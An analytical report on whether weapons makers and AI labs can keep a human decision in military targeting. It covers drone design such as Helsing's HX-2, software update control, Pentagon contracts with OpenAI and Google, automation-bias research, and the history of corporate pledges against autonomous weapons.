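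The technical specification might still require approval before a strike, since the German army has made its own modifications to both drones and will test them before deployment, but the specification does not seem to be public. Helsing's general principle does not guarantee such approval, because it allows a human on the loop. An "innovation clause" in the contracts also requires the companies to supply the latest technology. If a later software version can choose its own targets, the German army could receive that ability under the clause unless the specification excludes it.

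### What secrecy does to enforcement

Classified use makes almost every vendor's terms harder to enforce. Outside researchers, journalists and most of the vendor's own staff can't examine how soldiers use a model on a secret network. OpenAI's cleared employees may see a breach, but they can't describe it publicly or discuss the details with uncleared colleagues. The company could end the contract without explaining why, but if it sued, much of its evidence would be secret.

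Secrecy also affects the rules that a contract cites. OpenAI's clause depends on "Department policy", some of which is unpublished, such as the April targeting doctrine. Both the January memorandum and NSPM-11 provide for classified annexes. The public can't tell whether department policy still requires human control in a given case, and a company may not be able to either.

Contract terms that take effect before delivery are easier to enforce when military operations are secret. A vendor doesn't need to monitor a secret network to know that it left a search-and-attack mode out of its drone, and a parliament can refuse the next payment without watching a battle. A buyer's testers can check in peacetime whether a weapon waits for approval. After delivery, an approval step is useful only if the customer can't easily switch it off.

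## Can a weapon's design keep the human trigger in place?

A weapon's design can keep the human trigger in place, most reliably when the maker leaves out the ability to choose a target. Many newer weapons, apparently including Helsing's HX-2 strike drone, have that ability and wait for approval only because their software requires it. Whoever controls the software can change that after delivery. Even a trigger that stays in place may give a person little control if they have only a few seconds for each target.

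### Ways to build in a human decision

The simplest safeguard is to leave out target selection, so that a drone can steer only towards an object its operator has marked. According to NPR, The Fourth Law's drone works this way. But such a drone is useless where jamming starts before the operator has found a target.

A designer can instead let the weapon search and classify but keep the warhead unarmed until a person approves, so that a mistake by the recognition software can't cause an explosion by itself. How much the person decides depends on what the approval covers. If it covers one vehicle for the next 60 seconds, the person is choosing a target. Approving every vehicle in a valley until dark is closer to launching the hypothetical drone B.

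The designer also has to choose what a drone does when it loses its link to the operator. It can carry on, or it can return, shut down or neutralise itself, as Geneva Call's booklet for Ukrainian crews recommends. Palantir's *Submission to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee* (2023) calls the general principle "fail safe", meaning that engineers expect failures and make sure the system handles them without doing harm. Armies have more reason to resist this safeguard than any other, because it lets an enemy with a jammer stop every attack that nobody has approved yet.

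Limits on area, time and target type reduce what a weapon can attack without a human trigger, but they don't create one. Cutting drone B's flight from 20 minutes to five would reduce the area it can search from about seven square kilometres to under two. Palantir gave the example of a weapon that attacks only tanks, in certain weather and on certain terrain. It added that even this weapon might prove unfit for use after years of testing.

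Logs help investigators after an attack. Helsing's new targeting software, Clarity, records each decision and the person responsible, according to news.at's *Helsing gegen Palantir* (2026). A one-way drone destroys its memory when it strikes, so the record has to be kept elsewhere, and a drone without a communications link can't send one. Somebody also has to compare the log with what happened on the ground. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises the British defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, investigators can tell from a log who approved a strike but not whether it was a mistake.

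### How the HX-2 attacks

The HX-2 weighs 12 kilograms, flies up to 100 kilometres and carries a warhead of up to four kilograms. Niklas Köhler, a co-founder of Helsing, explained an attack to journalists, and UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* gives the sequence:

1. Another drone, or any other source, finds a target.
2. The HX-2 receives a report with coordinates and a description, such as a main battle tank.
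3. The operator orders the launch, and the drone flies to the area and looks for the reported target by itself.
4. The operator confirms that the drone has found the right target.
5. The drone attacks without further help.

The fourth step is a useful human trigger. Suppose the target is a tank 50 kilometres away and the drone cruises at 150 kilometres an hour, an invented figure. During the 20-minute flight, the tank could travel ten kilometres at 30 kilometres an hour, and another vehicle could take its place. The drone's software may recognise a tank, but it can't easily tell whether that tank is the original target.

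Helsing calls this arrangement a human "on the loop", although having to confirm the target puts the operator "in the loop". The company may just be using the term loosely, or it may want to leave room for a mode in which the operator only supervises, which its published principle would allow.

It is less clear what happens when jamming cuts the link. If the operator has already confirmed the target, the drone only has to keep tracking it, which is ordinary terminal guidance. Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK* describes this function. But Helsing also advertises that the drone can search for, re-identify and engage targets without a link. If the drone finds its target after losing the link, no operator can confirm it.

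Navy Leaders' *Helsing Launches HX-2 Strike Drone From Littoral Boat For First Time* (2026) repeats that claim and, a few lines later, says that a human stays in the loop for all strike decisions. Both can be true if the drone aborts its attack whenever the link fails before confirmation. They can also be true if Helsing counts the launch order as the strike decision, in which case nobody has to look at what the drone found. There seems to be no public explanation of which is the case.

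A planned improvement raises a similar problem. Köhler said that a tank crew can blind the drone with smoke during its final approach, and that a future version might wait and attack again once the smoke clears. By then the tank may have moved, another vehicle may have arrived, or the crew may have climbed out to surrender. The operator confirmed only what the drone could see before the smoke, so the safer design would require a new confirmation after the smoke clears.

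### A missing ability or a setting

The HX-2 already has automatic target recognition. In July 2025 Helsing's head of sales, Simon Brünjes, told journalists that Ukraine would not use this function, to avoid hitting civilian targets such as kindergartens (Fiorenza, in *Ukraine conflict*). His explanation is odd, since software trained to find tanks should not normally pick out a kindergarten. But his remark shows that the restraint at that point was Ukraine's choice, not a limit of the drone.

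Ukraine may have changed its mind. Geekweek's *Niemieckie drony HX-2 są do bani?* reports that the German newspaper Welt obtained a Ukrainian military document that listed the HX-2's limited ability to detect targets automatically as a fault. This suggests that the testers wanted the function, though perhaps only to help the operator, in which case a person would still approve the strike.

The same document recorded five hits in 14 attempts and unstable video. Helsing disputes this account and says the drone hit nearly every time in tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. The video matters as much as the hit rate here, because an operator can do little to check a target from a broken picture before confirming it.

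Calibre Defence reports that it would be "entirely feasible" for Helsing to let the AI make the decision to attack as well. The company leaves that decision to humans for ethical reasons and because Western armed forces demand a human in the loop. This is fairly good evidence of restraint, because Helsing appears to have most of the technology for full autonomy and has chosen not to offer it. But it also means that the human trigger depends on the company's choice and its customers' wishes, not on what the drone can do.

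A drone that lacks the ability to attack without its operator and one that has that ability disabled by a setting can look identical on a test range, because both wait for the operator. Enabling the first to attack on its own would require someone to develop, train and test new software, work that has already been done for the second.

Germany's latest trials don't show which applies to its own HX-2s. The HX-2 and Stark's Virtus both passed live-fire tests in the week of 9 November 2026. *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) describes both as weapons that search for targets before a human operator decides whether to authorise a strike. But the tests covered only the last part of an attack, from the approach to the explosion. The procurement office did not disclose how many shots it fired or how many hit, and it has not finished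 qualifying either drone. The remaining tests would be a good time to check what each drone does if it loses its link before anyone has confirmed a target.

### Who controls the updates

Software changes much faster than the rest of a weapon. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, point out that the software that enforces the rules of engagement can change while the hardware stays the same. They say software patches usually come weeks to months apart, and AI model updates hours apart. Helsing says it can update the HX-2 drone's software in flight, Calibre Defence reports. A ministry's tests of a drone therefore cover only the software version installed at the time, and the ministry would have to repeat the relevant tests whenever an update affected targeting.

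Whoever controls a weapon's software updates controls whether the human trigger stays in place. If only the vendor can issue updates, it can keep the trigger in place after delivery, but the army then depends on a company during a war. If the army can change the software itself, the human trigger lasts only as long as the army agrees with it.

European governments increasingly want to control weapons software themselves. On 4 November 2026, Germany's military procurement office took over the source code of MissionOSBw, Helsing's operating system for uncrewed combat aircraft. The office says in *Softwarekern in staatlicher Hand* (2026) that it and the armed forces can adapt the code for future weapons, and that developers can add or replace modules, including autonomy modules. MissionOSBw is a different product from the HX-2, and who controls updates to Germany's HX-2s does not seem to be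 public.

Helsing advertises the same independence for Clarity, which analyses intelligence and proposes targets. According to Trams's *Neue Software von Helsing*, it runs on the armed forces' own computers, under their sole control, and has no external off switch. This appeals to the many European buyers who worry that Washington could disable American software. But a vendor with no way to switch off a product can't stop a customer from misusing it. In the United States, NSPM-11 likewise directs agencies to make sure that companies can't disable systems the military relies on.

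One compromise would require both the vendor and the defence ministry to approve any change to how a weapon selects targets. The army could still fix navigation faults or add maps on its own. None of the companies discussed here appears to have announced such an arrangement.

### Asgard and the human who is there by policy

The British Army's Asgard is a network that connects sensors, command posts and weapons. The army tested it in Estonia in May 2025. Drone Wars UK's *Drone footage shows ‘manifestly unlawful’ US strike on civilians* reports that the trial used Anduril's Lattice for communications, Helsing's Altra to identify targets, and another program to match weapons to targets, assess the likely damage to civilians and support a legal review. The weapons included the HX-2. General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the army, said that a process that used to take hours or days now takes seconds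 or minutes.

Asgard currently has a human in the loop. However, The i Paper, as quoted by Drone Wars UK, reported that the system is "technically capable of running without human oversight". Insiders did not rule out letting the AI operate independently if ethical and legal considerations changed. If that is right, the ministry could remove the human trigger from Asgard by changing its policy, without buying anything new. The newspaper relied on unnamed insiders, though, and a network that can run without a person in an exercise may still do so badly in a war.

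Asgard also shows how hard it is for one vendor to guarantee a human decision. Helsing can build a confirmation step into the HX-2, but if another program in the network could send that confirmation, the drone could not detect that no person was involved. Drone Wars UK's *UK MoD awards 26 companies contracts to develop AI targeting system* reports that the defence ministry has since given 26 companies contracts for software that supports the "Decide" part of Asgard's cycle. Each company may supply only a small piece, so only the ministry can see whether the assembled system still requires a human decision.

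Palantir also lets customers decide how much of the targeting process to automate. Rozouvan (2026), in *Special Report*, writes that parts of its platform can be automated to the point where a human only approves the target and the system does everything else between the sensor and the weapon. In an example from a Palantir representative, the software sends the target straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to release the missile. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's British defence work, said a human remains in the loop but the system can adapt to how far a military "wants to automate targeting", within the law.

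### Does a model in the cloud stay out of weapons?

OpenAI argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because it supplies the models only from data centres. A weapon that must keep working when an enemy cuts its communications needs a model on board.

This is right about one part of the attack. A model in a data centre can't choose a target for a drone that has lost its link. A large model would probably also be too slow and big for the drone's split-second recognition.

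But a fully autonomous attack can combine two models. Suppose a large model, running only in a data centre, uses intelligence reports to estimate where enemy launchers are likely to be, divides the area among 20 drones and sends each one a description of what to attack. The drones then lose their links. A small vision model on each drone, made by another company, finds a vehicle that matches the description and steers the drone into it. No person has approved any of the vehicles. The large model did most of the analysis, though the small one made the final choice of target.

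Transformer quotes a source who told The Verge that OpenAI's technology could power everything up to the strike with "no guarantee a human oversees the final step". The source also doubted OpenAI's filters, because a classifier that checks requests to a model can't confirm whether a person later reviewed the target. Keeping the model in the cloud lets OpenAI examine those requests, but a request to plan a search may look the same whether or not a person will approve the strikes.

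A stronger design would withhold the output until a person had approved it. Helsing says a human must authorise each target before Clarity passes it to a weapon. An AI lab could similarly require that a named officer approve each target before its own model's output reaches a weapon. That would not control the small model on the drone, but it would stop the lab's larger model from directing an attack by itself. OpenAI's published contract terms contain no such requirement.

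### How much does the person who approves decide?

Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones and each drone proposes a target every two minutes. The operator would receive ten proposals a minute, which leaves six seconds for each decision. If 5 percent of the proposals were wrong, the operator would have to spot 30 mistakes among 600 proposals every hour. If a proper check took 30 seconds, the same drones would need five operators.

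The example is invented, but companies do advertise both swarms controlled by one person and decisions made within seconds. In a press release, Helsing describes swarms of HX-2s "controlled by single human operators". When Helsing announced a partnership with the Danish software company Systematic in September 2025, a Systematic spokesperson said its software could deliver a decision within three to six seconds, depending on the user (Howe (2025), in *DSEI UK 2025*). It isn't clear whether those seconds include a person checking a target. If they do, the person could probably check little more than whether the picture roughly matches the label.

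Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested this with 80 students on a simulated flight task. Half had a computer aid that warned them of events and recommended responses. The aid was usually right, and all the students had other instruments that were always right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly only about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When it gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it.

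These were students with little at stake, and trained soldiers might do better. But the students had reliable instruments to check against, while a drone operator may have only the video from the drone that proposed the target.

A much larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), suggests that people's experience of AI affects how much they rely on it. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This is a reason to train operators well, because a short introduction could make them more confident in the software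 without making them better at catching its mistakes. The participants were members of the public, though, and no lives depended on their answers.

The best-known reports of hurried approval in a real war concern Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as suspected militants. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its partner Local Call published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the Gaza war, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

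If that account is accurate, the approval did almost nothing to correct the software. An officer who checks only that a target is male can't tell when the system has mistaken a civilian man for a fighter. The officer's 20 seconds were already more than three times what the invented drone operator had, and more time would not have helped much without something else to check. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems are tools that help analysts, who must examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders can't establish how typical the 20 seconds were.

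Vendors reply that AI gives people more time to decide. Gundbert Scherf of Helsing said that soldiers have more time for human decisions because they no longer have to study image after image, according to Naanoo's *Helsing drängt auf "rein europäische" Verteidigung der Ostflanke*. If software cuts an hour's analysis to five minutes, a commander could spend 20 minutes on the decision and still finish sooner, but could also approve more targets in the same hour. The British Army presents Asgard as a way to "reduce decision-making time for strikes", so at least one buyer wants speed more than extra time to think.

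Scherf also said that no machine makes a decision in Helsing's products, but that is too strong. By Köhler's own account, the HX-2 itself determines which object matches the target report, and the operator then accepts or rejects the match.

### Do red lines miss most military AI?

Most military AI doesn't fire weapons. Asgard's decision software, Clarity, Maven and Lavender all propose targets to people, so a company could sell any of them without crossing a red line on full autonomy. Critics conclude that the red lines cover a rare kind of weapon but not the systems that already shape thousands of strikes. Chris Cole, director of Drone Wars UK, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting erodes human oversight and will inevitably kill more civilians.

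Palantir made part of this argument in 2023, although it sells such systems. It told the House of Lords that any definition focused exclusively on full autonomy is "problematic", because automating parts of the targeting process raises many of the same ethical questions. It wanted users to be able to examine the data behind a recommendation, and thought a human should still make the final decision.

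The line also gives vendors and armies a reason to stop just short of it. In Ethik und Militär's *If you do without superior technologies you forgo the ability to act*, a general defines 100 percent automation as autonomy, while "98 percent is just highly automated". An attack with 50 steps is 98 percent automated if software performs 49 of them. The percentage is the same whether the remaining step is a careful judgment or a tap on a screen.

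The best reply is that even a weak human trigger provides checks that good decision-support software doesn't. A person who has to approve each target can refuse, or ask for the attack to slow down when something looks wrong. The number of attacks also can't exceed the number people can approve. In the invented example that limit is 600 an hour, which is far too many for careful decisions, but without the trigger there would be no such limit. There is also a named person to question afterwards. And outsiders can test whether a weapon waits for approval much more easily than whether somebody thought hard enough.

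In Industriemagazin's *Politologe Sauer*, Frank Sauer, a German political scientist who has long studied autonomous weapons, calls the demand for a human in the loop too crude. He prefers meaningful human control, in which people understand the situation, can predict and if necessary influence what the weapon does, and answer for the result. He thinks a frigate facing nine fast missiles should fire automatically. He also accepts that a loitering munition will fly its last hundred metres on its own under jamming, because the army might otherwise use artillery shells, which nobody can steer after firing.

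Sauer's standard would rule out a Lavender-style approval, which a red line on full autonomy would allow. His comparison with artillery is fair for a drone whose operator has confirmed the target, but weaker for one that is still searching, because a shell can't look for another target. A vendor would find it hard to put his standard in a contract, since the two sides could dispute whether an officer understood the situation.

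The critics are right that a red line on full autonomy leaves most of the problem untouched. That is a reason to keep the red line and add limits on decision support. A vendor could cap how many proposals one operator receives, for example, or require the software to show evidence from a second source before anyone can approve a strike. Helsing comes closest, since it says Clarity proposes a target only when several independent sources agree. No vendor covered here seems to have promised a minimum time for a human decision.

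## Have earlier company refusals lasted?

Some earlier refusals have lasted, but Google and OpenAI both gave up theirs. Google ruled out weapons work in 2018 and deleted the rule in 2025. OpenAI banned all military use of its models until January 2024. Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian company, promised in 2014 not to build fully autonomous weapons, and there is no public sign that it has broken that promise. There is also no public sign that a customer ever asked Clearpath for such a weapon, so its record is only weak evidence that it would keep the promise if one did.

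### Promises about full autonomy

Clearpath, which makes uncrewed vehicles, had 56 employees in August 2014, and its clients included the Canadian and US defence departments. Its co-founder Ryan Gariepy wrote an open letter, reprinted in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014), and the company "vouched to not manufacture weaponized robots that remove humans from the loop". The campaign believed no company had made such a declaration before.

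The promise was narrow because the letter defined killer robots as systems in which a human does not make the final decision to take a potentially lethal action. It did not exclude a weapon that waits for approval. Clearpath also said it would keep supplying armed forces with autonomous systems, especially for logistics, reconnaissance, and search and rescue. Even so, Gariepy wrote that a company with military clients had more to lose than others by taking this position. A commentator in HuffPost's *Ethical Robot Companies* wrote that the position had a short-term impact on Clearpath's business potential. Nobody seems to have published a figure for the loss or named a contract that Clearpath gave up.

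Gariepy renewed his call for UN action in 2017, when he and other founders of AI and robotics companies signed a letter that Clearpath Robotics (2017) publicised. In October 2023 Rockwell Automation (2023), an American maker of factory automation, completed its purchase of Clearpath. Gariepy is now Rockwell's vice president for robotics, according to Control Global's *Rockwell Automation stakes its claim in the future of robotics*. Rockwell does not seem to have publicly repeated or withdrawn the promise. It bought Clearpath mainly for robots that move goods around factories, so it has little reason to build weapons and would probably lose no business by keeping the promise.

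A much larger group made a similar promise in 2018. The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) commits signatories to "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, by which it means fully autonomous ones. The Future of Life Institute (2018) announced that more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by the launch in July. The signatories included Clearpath, Google DeepMind, its chief executive Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk.

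The pledge has no penalty and no procedure for checking compliance, and it does not define "support". Google's 2026 agreement lets the Pentagon use its Gemini models for any lawful purpose, with a loosely worded limit on autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon used Gemini in a fully autonomous weapon, DeepMind would have supported that weapon on a strict reading of the pledge. DeepMind could reply that supplying a general-purpose model does not support any particular weapon. There is no public evidence of such a weapon, so DeepMind has not clearly broken the pledge. But under the terms Google accepted, it cannot ensure that DeepMind keeps the pledge.

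Musk signed as an individual when he pledged not to support autonomous weapons, and his AI company xAI did not exist until 2023, so the pledge never bound it. Tangermann's *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms* contrasts Musk's signature with his companies' entry in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest. UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest* lists xAI among the companies picked to compete and reports that the contest's later stages include "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination". Neither phrase means the machine must choose a target without approval, but xAI is competing to build much of the software that an autonomous weapon would need.

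### Promises about weapons in general

Google's promise went further than Clearpath's because it also covered weapons fired by humans. In September 2017 the company took a contract under Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone video. Although the software did not fire weapons, thousands of employees signed a petition against the contract in April 2018, and dozens resigned the following month, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018).

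On 7 June 2018 Google published AI principles that ruled out using AI for weapons or to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people" (*Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*). Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that other military work would continue, in areas such as cybersecurity and training. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018), the head of Google's cloud business, refused to cancel the Maven contract with the Pentagon, writing that the company "honors its contracts", but said it would not seek follow-on work. Google therefore gave up some business, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, and Palantir's targeting software still carries the name.

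Google's rule against pursuing AI for weapons lasted six years and eight months. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reports that in February 2025 the company removed a passage titled "AI applications we will not pursue", which had included weapons. Google instead promised to assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its potential risks. *Responsible AI*, the Google post that announced the change, added that the company would consider whether a project needed specially developed technology or could use what was already widely available.

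Google used that distinction in April 2026, when it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. UAS Vision reported that a spokesperson defended the agreement partly by arguing that giving access to existing models does not go as far as developing special ones for the Pentagon. The argument has some merit, because a company that trains a model to pick targets is more involved than one that sells a general model. But the 2018 rule did not exempt weapons built with off-the-shelf AI.

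Until January 2024, OpenAI had an even broader rule. Its usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses as well as weapons development. The Intercept reported that month that OpenAI had dropped the ban on military and warfare uses. Users still could not use its models to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI explained that the blanket ban had seemed to exclude work that many people would welcome, such as cybersecurity tools for the Pentagon's research agency. This objection was reasonable, but the company's military work later went beyond cybersecurity. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril on defences against drones, and in February 2026 it agreed to supply models for classified military use. Its remaining limit on autonomous weapons applies only where another rule requires human control.

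A pledge that six robotics firms made in October 2022 still seems to stand. Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath, Open Robotics and Unitree wrote that they would not "weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, or support others in doing so. The pledge, quoted in Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022), forbids arming these robots even if a person fires the weapon, so it is broader than Clearpath's 2014 commitment.

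The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots pointed out that the robot makers' pledge covered only certain robots and did not rule out working with armed forces (Fortune, 2022). The campaign had already objected that Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, develops tanks and unmanned weapon systems through a subsidiary. None of the six companies seems to have publicly withdrawn from the pledge. In August 2026 the Washington Post still contrasted leading robot makers' promises with the ambitions of Foundation, the company that wants to arm humanoid robots. That is only modest evidence that all six have kept their word, since a customer can mount a gun on a robot without telling its maker.

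### Why Google changed its mind

Pichai announced Google's rule in 2018 and was still chief executive when the company deleted it, so a change of leadership does not explain the reversal. Hassabis also signed the pledge against autonomous weapons in 2018 and later co-wrote the post that announced the new principles. Ownership did matter for DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 commentary, Hassabis sold the lab on condition that nothing like the Pentagon agreement would happen. If so, the condition did not stop Google from signing the agreement.

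Google explained its decision by citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" in a more complex geopolitical landscape. It wrote that democracies should lead and that companies and governments with shared values should support national security. The post did not mention China or Ukraine. The quoted phrase obviously refers to competition with China, and the war in Ukraine probably made weapons work more respectable, but Google did not say that either had changed its decision.

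Google may also have had political and business reasons for the change. It came a few weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration (Fortune, 2025). The Pentagon's agreements with major AI labs were worth up to $200 million each, according to Reuters, as cited in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). That is a small sum for Google, so it may have worried more about losing other government work to competitors than about the contract itself. By April 2026 OpenAI and xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and the government had punished Anthropic for refusing them.

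Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations, told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that technology companies outside the defence industry would not rush into it, because a scandal could damage their reputations and their business. By 2026, eight companies had agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. Concern for reputation may still make companies cautious about particular weapons, but it did not keep them out of military work.

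### What staff protest achieved

A petition signed by about 4,000 Google employees led the company not to renew its Maven contract in 2018. In April 2026, more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking CEO Sundar Pichai to reject all classified military work, but Google signed the Pentagon agreement within hours, according to IBTimes UK.

One reason for the difference is probably that refusing had become riskier. In 2018 Google could drop one small contract and keep its other government business. By 2026 the Pentagon wanted broad access to the company's main AI product, and Anthropic's exclusion had shown that a company could be shut out for refusing. The protest was also smaller, although its size may not be the most important factor.

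Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought that a few people who were hard to replace would have more influence than a hundred ordinary engineers. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes trying to recruit Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 pledge. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to act. Dean joined a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Turner doesn't think he used his position to stop Google's own agreement. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but by Turner's account it was not used before Google signed. This is only Turner's side of the story, and he lost the argument. Dean may have objected in private.

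Turner resigned in June. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director also left over the Pentagon work that month. The researchers Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori followed in October, according to the Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Liguori, who had once worked on AI for electricity grids, told Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that Dean left in August to found a start-up. Turner credited Dean with honouring the pledge but acknowledged that nothing public connects Dean's departure to the Pentagon.

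Resignations show that some employees will give up their jobs over a principle, but they can also weaken the next protest because the people most likely to object have left. DeepMind staff in Britain have instead voted to unionise. They want the 2018 commitment restored, an independent ethics body, and a right to refuse work on moral grounds, according to Outlook Business' *DeepMind Workers Revolt Against Google's Pentagon Partnership* (2026). Google does not seem to have agreed to any of these demands. A right to refuse would let employees avoid work they find immoral, but the company could give that work to someone else.

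### Do narrower promises last longer?

The promises differ in what they ruled out:

| Promise | What it ruled out | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearpath, 2014 | Full autonomy | No known breach, new owner |
| Google's AI principles, 2018 | All weapons | Removed in February 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute pledge, 2018 | Full autonomy | Still published, with no check on signatories |
| OpenAI's usage policy, until 2024 | All military use | Removed in January 2024 |
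| Six robotics firms, 2022 | Any weapon on general-purpose robots | No known withdrawal |

Both promises that the companies openly withdrew were broad. This makes sense, because a company that refuses all military work loses money whenever an armed force wants translation or cybersecurity software. If it refuses only full autonomy, it can still sell nearly everything its military customers currently buy, losing sales only when one wants a weapon that fires without a human decision.

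But the kind of company may matter more than the breadth of its promise. The robot makers' ban covers every weapon and still stands, perhaps because they sell mostly to factories, warehouses and laboratories. Google and OpenAI sell models that the Pentagon badly wants. A fair comparison would need two similar companies under similar pressure, one with a broad promise and one with a narrow one, and no such pair is available.

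### Why there is no failure rate

Two of the five promises in the table no longer stand, but these cases are too few and too well known to show how often refusals fail in general. Even if the five had been chosen at random, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 5 and 85 percent. A reversal by Google also attracts far more attention than a small company that keeps its word.

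Companies also have reasons to hide refusals. When Google left the drone swarm contest, it told the government that it lacked "resourcing", although records seen by Bloomberg showed that an ethics review had come first. The public learned of this eleven weeks later, and only because people talked to journalists. Google says it evaluates hundreds of government opportunities a year. If it had turned down others on ethical grounds and given the same reason, nobody outside the company and the government would know why.

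It is hard to check whether companies have kept their promises, even public ones. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their safety commitments to the US government, using only what the companies disclosed. The average score was 53 percent. A company that did the work without publishing evidence scored the same as one that did nothing, so the figure measures disclosure as much as conduct. None of the commitments was to refuse military work, and an outsider checking a promise about a classified weapon would have even less evidence.

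The 2018 pledge is the closest thing to a proper sample, because researchers could check whether each of the 160 or so organisations that signed it has kept it. Nobody seems to have published such a check. It would need to separate the signatories that could build a weapon from those that never would, such as University College London.

### What this means for today's red lines

Past reversals suggest that a change in a company's published policy can be an early sign of a military contract. OpenAI removed its military ban eleven months before announcing the Anduril partnership, and Google deleted its weapons clause almost 15 months before the classified agreement. Such an edit removes an obstacle to a sale, though it doesn't prove that one is coming. An unchanged pledge is a less reliable sign that a company will keep refusing, because DeepMind's signature stayed on the 2018 pledge while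 Google agreed to weaker terms.

None of these cases shows whether Anthropic will keep its limit on fully autonomous weapons. The limit is about as narrow as Clearpath's, which might help it last, but Anthropic is under far more pressure than Clearpath was. Anthropic has already accepted a large loss to keep the limit, which is better evidence of commitment than a signature. But Amodei tied the limit to today's models, so the company could later drop it without contradicting him.

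A change at Rheinmetall would be harder to spot than those at Google and OpenAI. Both had published rules, so journalists could notice when the companies removed the wording. Armin Papperger only described Rheinmetall's current position, so the company could start selling a fully autonomous weapon without removing a published rule.

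## Should the vendor or the state set the limit?

An elected government should decide when its forces may kill, but a company should stay free to decline to build a weapon it thinks unreliable or wrong. These two claims conflict less than they seemed to in the fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon, because the government can usually buy elsewhere if a company refuses before a sale. Binding international law would settle more than a company or a single government can. A conference in Geneva in November 2026 might have started work on such a law, but it put off the question for up to two years.

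### The case against a vendor's veto

Governments answer for the use of force in ways that companies don't. Voters can remove a government, a legislature can cut its budget and a court martial can try an officer. A company's chief executive is unelected and sees little of the secret intelligence behind a military decision. On this view, a company that decides which lawful operations may use its product has taken over a public power without the duties that go with it.

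Letting a vendor set the limit is most dangerous when it can do so in the middle of a war. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet. He later said that agreeing would have made his company complicit in a major escalation. Even if his reason was sound, one businessman made a decision that normally belongs to a government, and an army can't rely on a supplier who might do so again.

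Adam Bry, who runs the American drone maker Skydio, also objects to red lines. He said on a podcast in June that they lead to "adverse selection", according to DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026). Responsible customers respect a company's terms and go without, he argued, while adversaries and terrorists ignore them. He called the impulse to write such policies "dangerously misguided". He said soldiers are better placed than Silicon Valley engineers to decide how to use a drone, because soldiers answer to elected leaders.

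Skydio used to take a different position. In its principles of July 2020, it wrote "We will not put weapons on our drones" and said it would oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons. American soldiers have since used a 3D-printed attachment to drop live grenades from a Skydio drone at a training area in Germany, with a person controlling the release. Bry confirmed that the army had run such experiments and that people inside the company who wanted to stop them had not prevailed. The 2020 principles were still on Skydio's website when he spoke. He gave up the promise not to arm drones but did not directly repudiate the promise to oppose fully autonomous weapons.

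DroneXL finds Bry's argument coherent but self-serving, since it would remove every limit on his own company's products. The argument works against licence terms, which an enemy can ignore, but not against leaving a capability out of the product. If Skydio never writes software that selects people as targets, a terrorist who gets hold of its drone has to write that software or find it elsewhere. Bry also overlooks that a red line can be meant for responsible customers, such as an army that would use an unreliable weapon in good faith.

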